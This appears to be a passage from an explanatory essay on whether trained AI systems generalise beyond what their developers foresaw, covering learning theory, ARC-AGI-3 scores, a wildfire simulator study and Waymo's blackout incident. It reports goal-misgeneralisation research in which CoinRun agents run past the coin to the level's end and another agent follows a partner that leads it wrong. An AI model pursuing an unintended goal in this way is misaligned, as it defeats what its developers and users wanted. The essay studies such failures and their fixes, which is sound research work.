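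David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this in the 1990s. Wolpert summarized the result as "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". He applied it even to *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between algorithms. Engineers hold back part of the training data, try each algorithm on it, and keep the one that does best, but on Wolpert's average, keeping the one that does worst is just as good.

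Wolpert restated the result in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) and gave a formula that is more useful to a designer. Roughly, a learner's performance depends on how well the rules it favours match those likely to be true. Fit is a property of the learner and its problems together, as Alexander thought it was of form and context.

### Is every labelling equally likely?

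The average in the porridge table gives the four possibilities equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on work by Bharat Rao and colleagues, object that this amounts to assuming a coin toss decides the taste of each untried bowl. Nobody can learn anything in such a world, so no method of learning beats the others there. If there were instead a 70 per cent chance that neither untried bowl was tasty and a 10 per cent chance of each other possibility, the sensible learner would be wrong 20 per cent of the time and the perverse one would be wrong 80 per cent of the time.

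There is good evidence that real problems are not like coin tosses. A million emails can be labelled with a list of binary digits, 1 for spam and 0 for wanted. If a coin decided every digit, there would be less than one chance in a thousand that any description of the list, given the emails, was more than ten digits shorter than the list. If a filter with scores for 3,000 words labels 98 per cent of real emails correctly, storing the scores takes about 96,000 digits and recording its errors takes about 141,000. The total is less than a quarter of the million digits in the full list, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the mathematics of learning, accordingly treats the worlds in which learning fails as artificial cases to be excluded.

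Wolpert accepts that some algorithms work better than others in practice, but he argues that nobody can justify this without assuming something about the world. He says whoever uses an algorithm must show that the assumption is true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has no better justification for weighting all the possibilities equally. They seem right, but the evidence from past emails doesn't answer Hume, because it shows only that emails have followed patterns until now.

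A weaker claim holds even if situations are not weighted equally. For every learner that derives a rule from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This is a problem for a designer who hopes to install one all-purpose learner and leave the rest to the data.

### Choosing the candidates

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms were designed to take a *model* as well as data. A model here is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One common method picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. With *M* candidates and *n* training examples, the method's expected error on new cases exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *M* ÷ 2*n*).

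With 2,000 emails and 1,000 candidate rules, this limit is about 4 percentage points. A million candidates raise it only to about 6 points. If the designer instead admits every possible rule based on 20 yes-or-no features of an email, the limit is about 1,350 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

This gives a reason to prefer the method to its opposite. Picking the candidate with the most mistakes tends, with enough data, to find the worst one available. But the guarantee is relative to the candidates, so if the best of them is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the method can't do better. The guarantee also assumes that new emails come from the same source as the training emails, with the same probabilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that someone still has to justify the choice of candidates. Any justification from earlier experience has assumptions of its own, and trying to justify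 those raises Hume's problem again.

In large neural networks, the prior assumption is much harder to find. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that standard image-recognition networks could fit random labels, so the set of candidate rules hardly restricts what they can learn. Their ability to generalise on real images must come largely from how the design and the training method favour some rules over others. Their designers have made an assumption without writing it down, like Alexander's designer, who never lists an electric charge among the faults a button might have.

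### From one person's mail to another's

In deployment, new cases often come from a different source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a spam filter that a company has trained on its existing users' mail and wants to give to a new user. They proved a limit on the filter's error for the new user, which is the sum of three quantities:

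- the filter's error on the existing users' mail;
- the distance between the two sets of conditions;
- the combined error of the best single rule for both.

To find the distance, take any two rules that the algorithm could have chosen and compare how often they disagree on each kind of mail. Two rules might disagree on 2 per cent of the existing users' emails and 12 per cent of the new user's, a difference of 10 points. The distance is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. (Ben-David and colleagues define it as twice this and then halve it in the formula.)

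Suppose the filter is wrong on 3 per cent of the existing users' mail, and the best single rule for both is wrong on 1 per cent of the existing users' mail and 3 per cent of the new user's. The filter and the best rule then disagree on at most 3 + 1 = 4 per cent of the existing users' mail. If the distance is 10 points, they disagree on at most 4 + 10 = 14 per cent of the new user's mail. The best rule is wrong on 3 per cent of the new user's mail, so the filter is wrong on at most 14 + 3 = 17 per cent of it.

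| Term | In the example | Can the designer know it before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the existing users' mail | 3% | Yes, from labelled test data |
| Distance between the two kinds of mail | 10% | Only with a sample of the new user's mail, which doesn't need labels |
| Combined error of the best single rule | 1% + 3% | No, because that takes labels from the new user |

A designer who has some of the new user's emails can roughly estimate their distance from the training emails by training a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier can hardly do so, the sets are probably close. But nobody has a sample of next year's mail, so the designer can only forecast its distance.

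The designer has to assume that the error of the best single rule is small, which is reasonable if people mostly agree about what counts as spam. But suppose the new user runs a pharmacy and wants the advertisements for medicines that everyone else throws away. Even if the pharmacist gets the same mix of emails as other people, so that the distance is zero, the filter will still fail. No amount of unlabelled mail would reveal the problem, because only the correct labels have changed.

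The limit is also loose. Engineers who estimate the distance from samples must add an allowance for chance. For a filter that adds up scores for 99 words, this allowance is more than 20 percentage points even with a million emails of each kind. A large total therefore doesn't prove that a filter will fail. The formula is more useful for listing what a designer is relying on.

### Ten weather services

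A system that keeps learning during deployment may not need a sample of future conditions. For one kind of learning, mathematicians have proved a guarantee that holds whatever those conditions are.

Suppose a householder hears ten weather services predict frost or no frost each evening, and one of the services is never wrong. The householder doesn't know which one, so they follow the majority of the services that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the householder is wrong, at least half of those services were wrong too and are no longer counted, so the householder can be wrong at most three times.

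If no service is perfect, the householder can give each one a weight of 1 and halve it after every mistake instead of dropping the service. When the householder follows the weighted majority and is wrong, services with at least half the total weight were wrong, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. If the best service makes 20 mistakes, its weight ends at (½)²⁰, and the total can't be smaller than that. After *m* mistakes by the householder, 10 × (¾)*ᵐ* must be at least (½)²⁰, so *m* is at most 56.

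For predictions that can be averaged, such as temperatures, the guarantee is much better. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi present it in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), which calls each source of advice an *expert*. A *loss* between 0 and 1 measures how bad each prediction was. The learner averages the experts' predictions, giving less weight to experts with larger past losses. The learner's *regret* is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best expert. With *N* experts and *T* rounds, the regret is at most √((*T* ln *N*) ÷ 2).

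With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the limit on regret is about 34. If the temperatures and forecasts lie within a range of 30°C, and the loss is the error divided by 30, a regret of 34 over 1,000 days means the householder's average error is about 1°C larger than the best service's. Over 10,000 days, the limit on this difference falls to about a third of a degree. Having a thousand services instead of ten would raise the 1,000-day limit on regret only from 34 to 59. Setting the weights in the best way requires the number of rounds, but a version of the learner that works without that number has a limit of about 68 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds.

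The proof requires no assumption about the weather. It holds even if the climate changes halfway through, or if an enemy who knows the method chooses each day's temperature to make the householder do badly. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) also made no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. They studied yes-or-no predictions, which can't be averaged, so their learner chooses partly at random and the guarantee covers the learner's expected number of mistakes.

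This guarantee doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. If coin tosses decided whether there was frost, every service would be wrong about half the time, and so would the householder. The guarantee would still hold, because it is only that the householder will do nearly as well as the best service.

### What the guarantee leaves to the designer

The designer still has to choose the experts. If all ten services predict temperatures 10°C too high every day, so will the householder. The guarantee is also less useful if different experts are best at different times. Suppose one service is perfect for the first 500 days and wrong by 6°C for the rest, another is the reverse, and no other service does better overall. Each of the two has an average error of 3°C, so the guarantee allows the householder an average error of about 4°C, although switching between them after day 500 would have avoided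 every error. In 1998 Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published methods with guarantees relative to the best sequence of experts, but these guarantees weaken as the number of switches increases.

The designer also decides what counts as a loss and how large it can be. An error of 3°C matters much more on a freezing night than on a mild one. Suppose the householder measures loss in pounds instead of degrees, and burst pipes on a single night can cost £5,000. The limit on the excess cost over 1,000 days is then about £170,000. The actual excess may be far smaller, but a guarantee this large offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to rely on the method.

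Finally, the learner has to find out each outcome and survive to the next round. A small average regret doesn't help if one error ends the game. Regret also compares the learner with the experts only on the outcomes that actually occurred, so it ignores how following a different expert from the start could have changed later outcomes, as it can in a negotiation.

The designer needs reason to think that at least one expert on the list will do reasonably well in the conditions the system meets, but doesn't need to know those conditions or even their probabilities. This requires a forecast about the experts, which is much easier to make than a forecast of the weather for the next three years.

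### Does a capable agent need a model of the world?

Many systems have to choose actions in changing circumstances without a list of good advisers. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot could respond directly to what it senses, since the world is its own best model. Roger Conant and Ashby had taken a different view in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that Conant and Ashby proved less than their title suggests, because a regulator can satisfy their theorem just by responding in a fixed way to the state of the system.

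Richens and Everitt proved a more specific result, about *causal models*. A causal model represents what affects what, and how strongly, so someone can use it to work out the effects of a change. Correlations alone aren't enough for this. Barometers fall before storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. They showed that an agent that makes nearly the best decisions after a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The smaller its losses compared with the best possible decisions, the more accurate the model has to be.

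The proof shows how an observer could recover the model from the agent's decisions. In an invented example, a doctor must decide whether to give antibiotics to patients with identical symptoms. The drug helps a patient with a bacterial infection as much as it harms one without, so it is worth giving if more than half of the patients have a bacterial infection. The observer tells the doctor that a random share of the patients have just caught one and the rest are as before. If the doctor starts to prescribe when that share reaches 37.5 per cent, the usual rate of infection must be 20 per cent, because 0.375 + (0.625 × 0.2) = 0.5. The observer can then ask what the doctor would do if everyone had been vaccinated, and learn how vaccination affects infection from the new share at which the doctor starts to prescribe.

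The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well after changes to every relevant part of its environment, including random mixtures of changes like the one on the ward. Its decisions must not alter the parts of the environment that determine how well it does, so the theorem doesn't cover driving, where steering changes the car's position. The agent is also told what has changed. This makes the theorem stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change must take at least as much knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete model.

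The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Data about symptoms and diseases may fit equally well whether the disease causes the symptom or the reverse. A change that affects only the symptom would have different results in the two cases, so a learner can't prepare for it from those data alone. This is the same problem Mitchell described, but about causes instead of labels. The designer has to provide data from experiments or other conditions, or assume something about the causes.

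### Long goals and rare events

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to agents whose actions change their surroundings. The agents' goals are sequences of steps, such as those needed to repair a machine. The paper examines whether an agent that succeeds at many such goals must be able to predict what its actions will do.

Again, the proof recovers the predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's attempts to loosen a bolt sometimes fail. An observer offers it two goals, loosening at most 30 bolts in 100 attempts or loosening more than 30, and sees which one it pursues. The observer then repeats the test with thresholds other than 30. The threshold at which a competent robot changes its choice reveals roughly how often its attempts succeed.

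If the agent can handle goals of up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always within a fraction *δ* of the best possible, the observer can recover the probability *P* of any result of an action with an error of at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))). For an event with a 50 per cent chance and a *δ* of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for goals of up to 51 steps, and about 3 points for goals of up to 501. An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a model, because it can learn which action is best without learning how likely any result is.

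The formula is less reassuring about rare events. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of starting a fire, an agent that handles goals of up to 51 steps could be wrong about that chance by 2 percentage points. It could therefore treat a fire as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited goals need to learn only the more common results of their actions. A designer worried about fires can't infer from an agent's general success that it has learned about them.

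Critics can fairly ask whether a model that an observer has to extract is really the agent's model. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to decide what to do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the term very broadly, allowing that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. There is some evidence that systems can use what they represent. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it represented the board internally. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

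If these theorems apply to a system, its designer can know much less about the conditions than the system has to learn. The designer of the repair robot doesn't have to know how often each bolt sticks, because the robot can learn that in training. But the designer has to choose training conditions that make this possible, and has to expect bolts to behave in much the same way afterwards. Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change and that the agent can see the whole state of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

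Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other. That rules out permanent damage, so their theorem doesn't cover a robot that can wreck the machine it is supposed to repair.

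## Can trained systems handle situations their developers did not foresee?

When a robot handles a situation that was not in its training, it may have learned a general skill, or its designer may have anticipated the problem. Many robot vacuum cleaners stop at the top of the first staircase they reach because the manufacturer anticipated stairs and fitted sensors that shine infrared light at the floor and detect when little of it comes back. A black rug also reflects little infrared light, so some of these robots treat it as a drop and do not cross it.

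*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation in AI. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations new to the system, while *developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. A vacuum cleaner that stops at its first staircase shows only system-centric generalisation, as does a spam filter that does well on test emails.

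As Chollet pointed out, developers can raise a system's skill by building in their own knowledge or adding training data. A high test score may therefore reflect how well the developer foresaw the test. That is good enough if the developer can also foresee the conditions of use. If not, the system needs developer-aware generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

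Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. A program that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs of the usual kind shows *local* generalisation. A system with *broad* generalisation can handle a whole category of tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. His examples were a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought that only humans, and perhaps other intelligent species, had achieved it, and that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

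Language models make it harder to tell whether a situation is new, because they train on far more text than any developer could read. A problem the developers did not foresee can still be in the training data. A fair test has to use problems that the developers did not foresee and that are not in the training data, so the testers have to keep the test secret.

### Games without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of such tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation kept the official test puzzles private, but they were similar to the published ones, so a developer could generate millions more of the same kind and train on them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this has happened, deliberately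 or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used ARC's numbers for colours, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its numbering.

The third version, released in March 2026, uses games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. AI systems learn from their prompt only that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to reply. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

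There are 135 games, of which 110 are private. The private games are harder than the public ones, and their rules deliberately have little in common with the public games' rules. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it therefore means that some people have beaten each game, not that a typical person can beat them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

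The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a typical human who completed it. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets (10 ÷ 20)² = 25 per cent. Thinking between actions does not affect the score. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. An AI that completes the first three levels in as many actions as the human and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

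At the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models, at 0.50 per cent. An AI could get about the same score by completing the introductory level at human speed in one game out of thirteen and failing everything else. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when the foundation was still comparing AI systems with the second-best of the ten human testers.

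### One harness, two games

Developers can improve a model's score with a *harness*, software that controls what the model sees and remembers and which tools it can use. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

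The harness did extremely well on one game and failed completely on another, and neither is among the three that *ARC-AGI-3* lists as the researchers' targets. On that description, both games were new, so the result isn't a clean comparison of seen and unseen games. It still shows how unreliable a developer's strategies can be outside the cases they were written for. The foundation goes further and concludes that a harness's success on games its makers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't, and The Decoder likewise describes the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

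Other results show more clearly how much people can contribute to a score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that scored 95.3 per cent on the public games. The foundation had put as much human intelligence into that harness as it could. It also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the same games by replaying human players' moves. For this reason, its official leaderboard uses only private games.

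### What the model can remember

Scores rose quickly over the summer. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's new model. Anthropic didn't explain the gain, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggested that specially prepared training data and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had probably contributed. It added that independent tests pointed to a narrower improvement.

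Five days later, OpenAI argued that the standard test had been handicapping its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record of play grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

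The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but OpenAI's figure came from the public games, which are easier. In the same article, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, as long as testers reported them. That distinction seems sensible, since letting the player remember a game requires no prior knowledge of that game.

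In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two setups. With the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model selects, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's methods of preserving reasoning and summarising long histories, it scored 99.9 per cent. In a run with those methods at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

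Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. These notes resemble the world model that a competent agent must have under Richens and colleagues' theorem, except that Astra built its model after encountering the game.

### How new were the games to OpenAI?

These scores are strong evidence of system-centric generalisation, because the games were private and unlike the public ones, but weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation. The format had been public since March, and the foundation had previewed an early version in the summer of 2025. A developer could have invented thousands of games with the same grid and controls and trained a model on them. The foundation had warned of this, which it calls domain-specific overfitting, and the scores don't measure how much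 of it took place.

Even so, a developer who prepares this way has foreseen the type of game but not the particular games in the test. If the foundation succeeded in making the private games different, Astra still had to work out each one's rules and goal. No one at OpenAI could have listed those rules in February, before the release, but by September a model could discover them faster than most people.

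ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the test has a tightly bounded format and its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations in the real world. Determinism makes learning much easier, because an action that opens a door once will open it again in the same circumstances, so a single observation can establish a rule. A doctor who sees one patient recover after taking a drug has learned much less. The games also pause while the player thinks, and a bad move usually sets the player back only a few actions.

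### An agent that ran to the right

In the games, a score shows whether the player found the goal. A system can also handle new surroundings skilfully while pursuing something its developer didn't intend. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over pits and dodges monsters to reach a coin. A program can generate as many CoinRun levels as researchers want.

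In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the data favoured one over the other. Mitchell described the same problem with rules for sorting emails, but here the competing rules concern what to pursue. Chollet had pointed out three years earlier that new CoinRun levels test only local generalisation, because they come from the same generator as the training levels. An agent could therefore do well on any number of them without showing what it would do when the coin moved.

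When Langosco's team moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, agents went for it much more often. This fix is easy, but someone has to think of varying the coin's position first. The researchers had created the problem on purpose, but a developer who had never noticed that the coin was always on the right wouldn't have known to move it.

Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described the same kind of failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points.

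In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined the inside of a network from one of Langosco's other experiments, which had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of a maze. Parts of the network tracked the cheese even when it was somewhere else, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering those parts. So when the agent went to the corner, it had not necessarily failed to detect the cheese.

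In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training such agents more on levels where they have high regret, meaning that their reward falls far short of the best possible. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one training level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs to the right loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward, so ordinary training has little effect on the habit. But its regret on that one level is as large as it can be, so under the proposed method the agent will practise that level much more often.

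Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent can have this kind of fault even if it does nearly as well as possible on average, but not if its largest regret is close to the minimum. In their simulations, existing regret-based methods were more reliable than ordinary training, though they didn't always succeed. With these methods, the developer no longer has to know which levels matter or how common they will be, but still has to foresee the range of places where a coin might be, because the generator must be able to produce the unusual level.

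### A third wildfire

*Brittle by Design* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, October 2026) tested the value of varied training on a more realistic task, in which systems learned to coordinate ten firefighting aircraft in a simulator from the German Aerospace Center. Every ten minutes, the system chose a tactic for each aircraft, such as protecting houses or building a line around the fire.

The researchers used two landscapes for training, one based on Palisades, the Californian community that burned in January 2025, and the other on an invented fire near a small town in the Pyrenees. One coordinator trained only on Palisades, one only on the Pyrenees, and one on both, each with a total of 150,000 simulated fires. The researchers then tested all three on Salamis, a Greek island not used in training.

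A score of 1 means no damage. The score falls as the area burned, cost, emissions and deaths rise, and drops by a further point if the fire escapes the map. Each figure is an average over 1,000 fires.

| How the tactics were chosen | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Coordinator trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
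| Coordinator trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| At random | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained in the Palisades contained 98 per cent of fires there, but on Salamis it did worse than choosing tactics at random. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the Palisades was too easy. Even random tactics contained 88 per cent of fires there, so training did little to favour tactics that would work in harder conditions. The Pyrenees were so difficult that most fires escaped whatever the aircraft did, but what the coordinator trained there learned was useful in both other places.

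Variation within a landscape also mattered. The researchers trained another coordinator on Pyrenean fires that always started at the same point. It scored 0.927 on fires that started there and −0.069 on fires that started elsewhere in the same four square kilometres. Like the agent in CoinRun, it had learned to depend on something that never changed in training.

In harsher weather, the coordinator trained on both landscapes failed in a different way. Its tactics were still better than the fixed rule's, but many more fires escaped. When the researchers made Palisades 5°C hotter, with drier air and 20 per cent more wind, the coordinator's score fell from 0.973 to 0.380, while the fixed rule's fell to 0.148.

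The study is good evidence for training on several demanding scenarios, but much weaker evidence that a system can handle what its developers did not foresee. The new island, Salamis, had the same aircraft, tactics and laws of fire as the training landscapes, and its difficulty lay between theirs. The coordinators' input even included a label with room for three scenarios, although no coordinator trained on more than two. A test on one new island also can't show how the coordinators would do on another.

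### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Driverless taxis have to deal with situations that no simulator produced. Their makers limit the problem by restricting where and when the cars drive. The engineering body SAE International calls the conditions in which an automated car is designed to work its *operational design domain*. These conditions may include particular streets, speeds, times of day and kinds of weather. California requires companies to declare this domain before they put driverless cars on public roads, and to certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it.

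Waymo's taxis are at what SAE calls Level 4, which means they drive themselves within a declared domain and must reach a safe stop without human help if they can't continue. A Level 5 car, Chollet's example of broad generalisation, would not be limited to a domain. The developer of a Level 4 car can exclude snow, for instance, instead of preparing the car for it, but has to think of snow in order to exclude it. Conditions inside the domain can also combine in ways the developer didn't list. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent have more than a million possible combinations.

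On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and stayed there, which added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service.

In an account published a few days later, Waymo said it had foreseen dark traffic lights. Its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. Sometimes, however, a car sends staff a request to confirm its decision. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

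Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 5. If the power cut raises this to 50, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait nearly four minutes for an answer. Each request is routine, and the staff could easily handle them all if they came on different days, but a citywide power cut, like the recession in the eviction example, affects many cases at once.

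Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and it planned to improve its emergency procedures and coordination with the city. The account comes from a company with a reputation to protect, and the figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how many went smoothly. The example is still useful because Waymo had anticipated that a car might meet a dark traffic light, but not that a large fleet would meet thousands of them in an afternoon. Engineers would not have found this problem by testing one car at one junction.

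### Environments that can't be sampled

Some critics think that failures outside the training conditions can't be engineered away. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that machines will never have general intelligence. The part of their case that concerns new situations goes roughly like this:

1. The mathematical guarantees of machine learning assume that the training data and the conditions of use come from the same fixed distribution.
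2. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing and have no fixed distribution.
3. So no set of training data can adequately represent the situations a machine will meet.
4. So no machine will be able to cope with them as people do.

Landgrebe and Smith express the second step in terms of *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They give an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the two averages differ. A gambler's money grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, the money grows by 5 per cent a round, so £100 becomes about £13,000 after 100 rounds. But a gambler who wins half of those rounds ends up with 100 × (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰, or about 52p.

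The example shows that averages can mislead, but not that the process is hard to learn. Anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the odds and then apply Kelly's rule, which here means betting a quarter of their money each round. With the same wins and losses, that gambler would finish with about £186. Landgrebe and Smith warn that regularities in such a simple case don't carry over to real complex systems. That is fair, but their argument then depends on the claim that real environments contain no lasting structure a machine could use, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish this.

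The first step is correct, as CoinRun illustrates. The agent's success in training did not guarantee success once the coin moved. But the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. The wildfire coordinators had no guarantee on Salamis either, and two of the three did well there.

It is also hard to see why being unable to sample the future would stop machines but not people, who can learn only from the past too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human brains can respond suitably to unforeseen situations without preparation, and that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a brain. Even if they are right about brains, a machine might cope in some simpler way, as the immune system does with new chemicals.

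Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material is new, kept out of training and continually renewed. They have good reason to distrust many existing tests. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming, it found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and some models could reproduce answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test doesn't prove that machines lack the ability it was meant to measure.

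ARC-AGI-3 is not a perfect version of the test Landgrebe and Smith describe, because the foundation doesn't continually replace its private games. But it kept those games out of training and made them unlike the public ones, and Astra's score of 99.9 per cent counts heavily against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a deterministic game with a fixed goal is the kind of system mathematics can capture. If so, the results don't show whether machines can cope with open-ended surroundings, and the claim that machines can't handle material absent from their training is too broad.

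### Systems that stop learning

Another criticism is that machines could cope with change, but current ones are built the wrong way. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment. Engineers collect the data, choose the training method and build a new model when conditions change. They argue that larger training sets won't solve this, because real life always contains rare cases and keeps changing.

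Some researchers propose a system that learns by observing and acting, with a controller that switches between the two and selects the data to use. They would create the controller through a process like evolution, simulating each system's lifetime of learning and using the most successful systems to shape the next generation. They concede that this would take millions of simulated lifetimes and that fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. The designer would specify only the simulated environments and the measure of success, but that still leaves a lot for the designer to decide. In the wildfire study, the choice of training environment could determine whether a system was useful or worse than random.

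In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues suggested comparing people and machines by how many attempts they need to learn a new video game. ARC-AGI-3 makes almost the same comparison by counting actions, and within six months Astra did better on it than the typical human. Astra was not retrained, but kept its notes and reasoning from one move to the next. The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent suggests that failing to retain information partly explained what had looked like an inability to learn.

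Dupoux and colleagues knew that models could adapt during use, but regarded the methods for doing so as minor variations on a rigid system. That judgement was reasonable when the best score was below 1 per cent. It now seems wrong for short tasks whose whole history fits into a model's working memory. It may still be right for longer tasks, because a model that has mastered a game in one conversation will have to start again in the next unless someone gives it notes from the first.

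The criticism applies well to the other systems. The CoinRun agent and the fire coordinators had stopped learning before the researchers tested them, and Waymo's engineers, not its cars, changed the procedure for dark junctions. But continued learning might not have helped. The CoinRun agent would have needed a reward to show that it had missed something, and in deployment there may be nobody to provide one. New learning can also damage old skills. When Çetinkaya and colleagues trained a coordinator on the two landscapes one after the other instead of together, its average score fell from 0.495 to 0.467, perhaps because it had partly forgotten the first.

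Dupoux and colleagues also warn that a system becomes harder to control as it gains more freedom to explore. Engineers can test an update before sending it to a fleet of taxis, but a taxi that revised its own rule for crossing dark junctions would need another way to find out whether the new rule was better before it hit anyone.

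## When can errors be left for correction after deployment?

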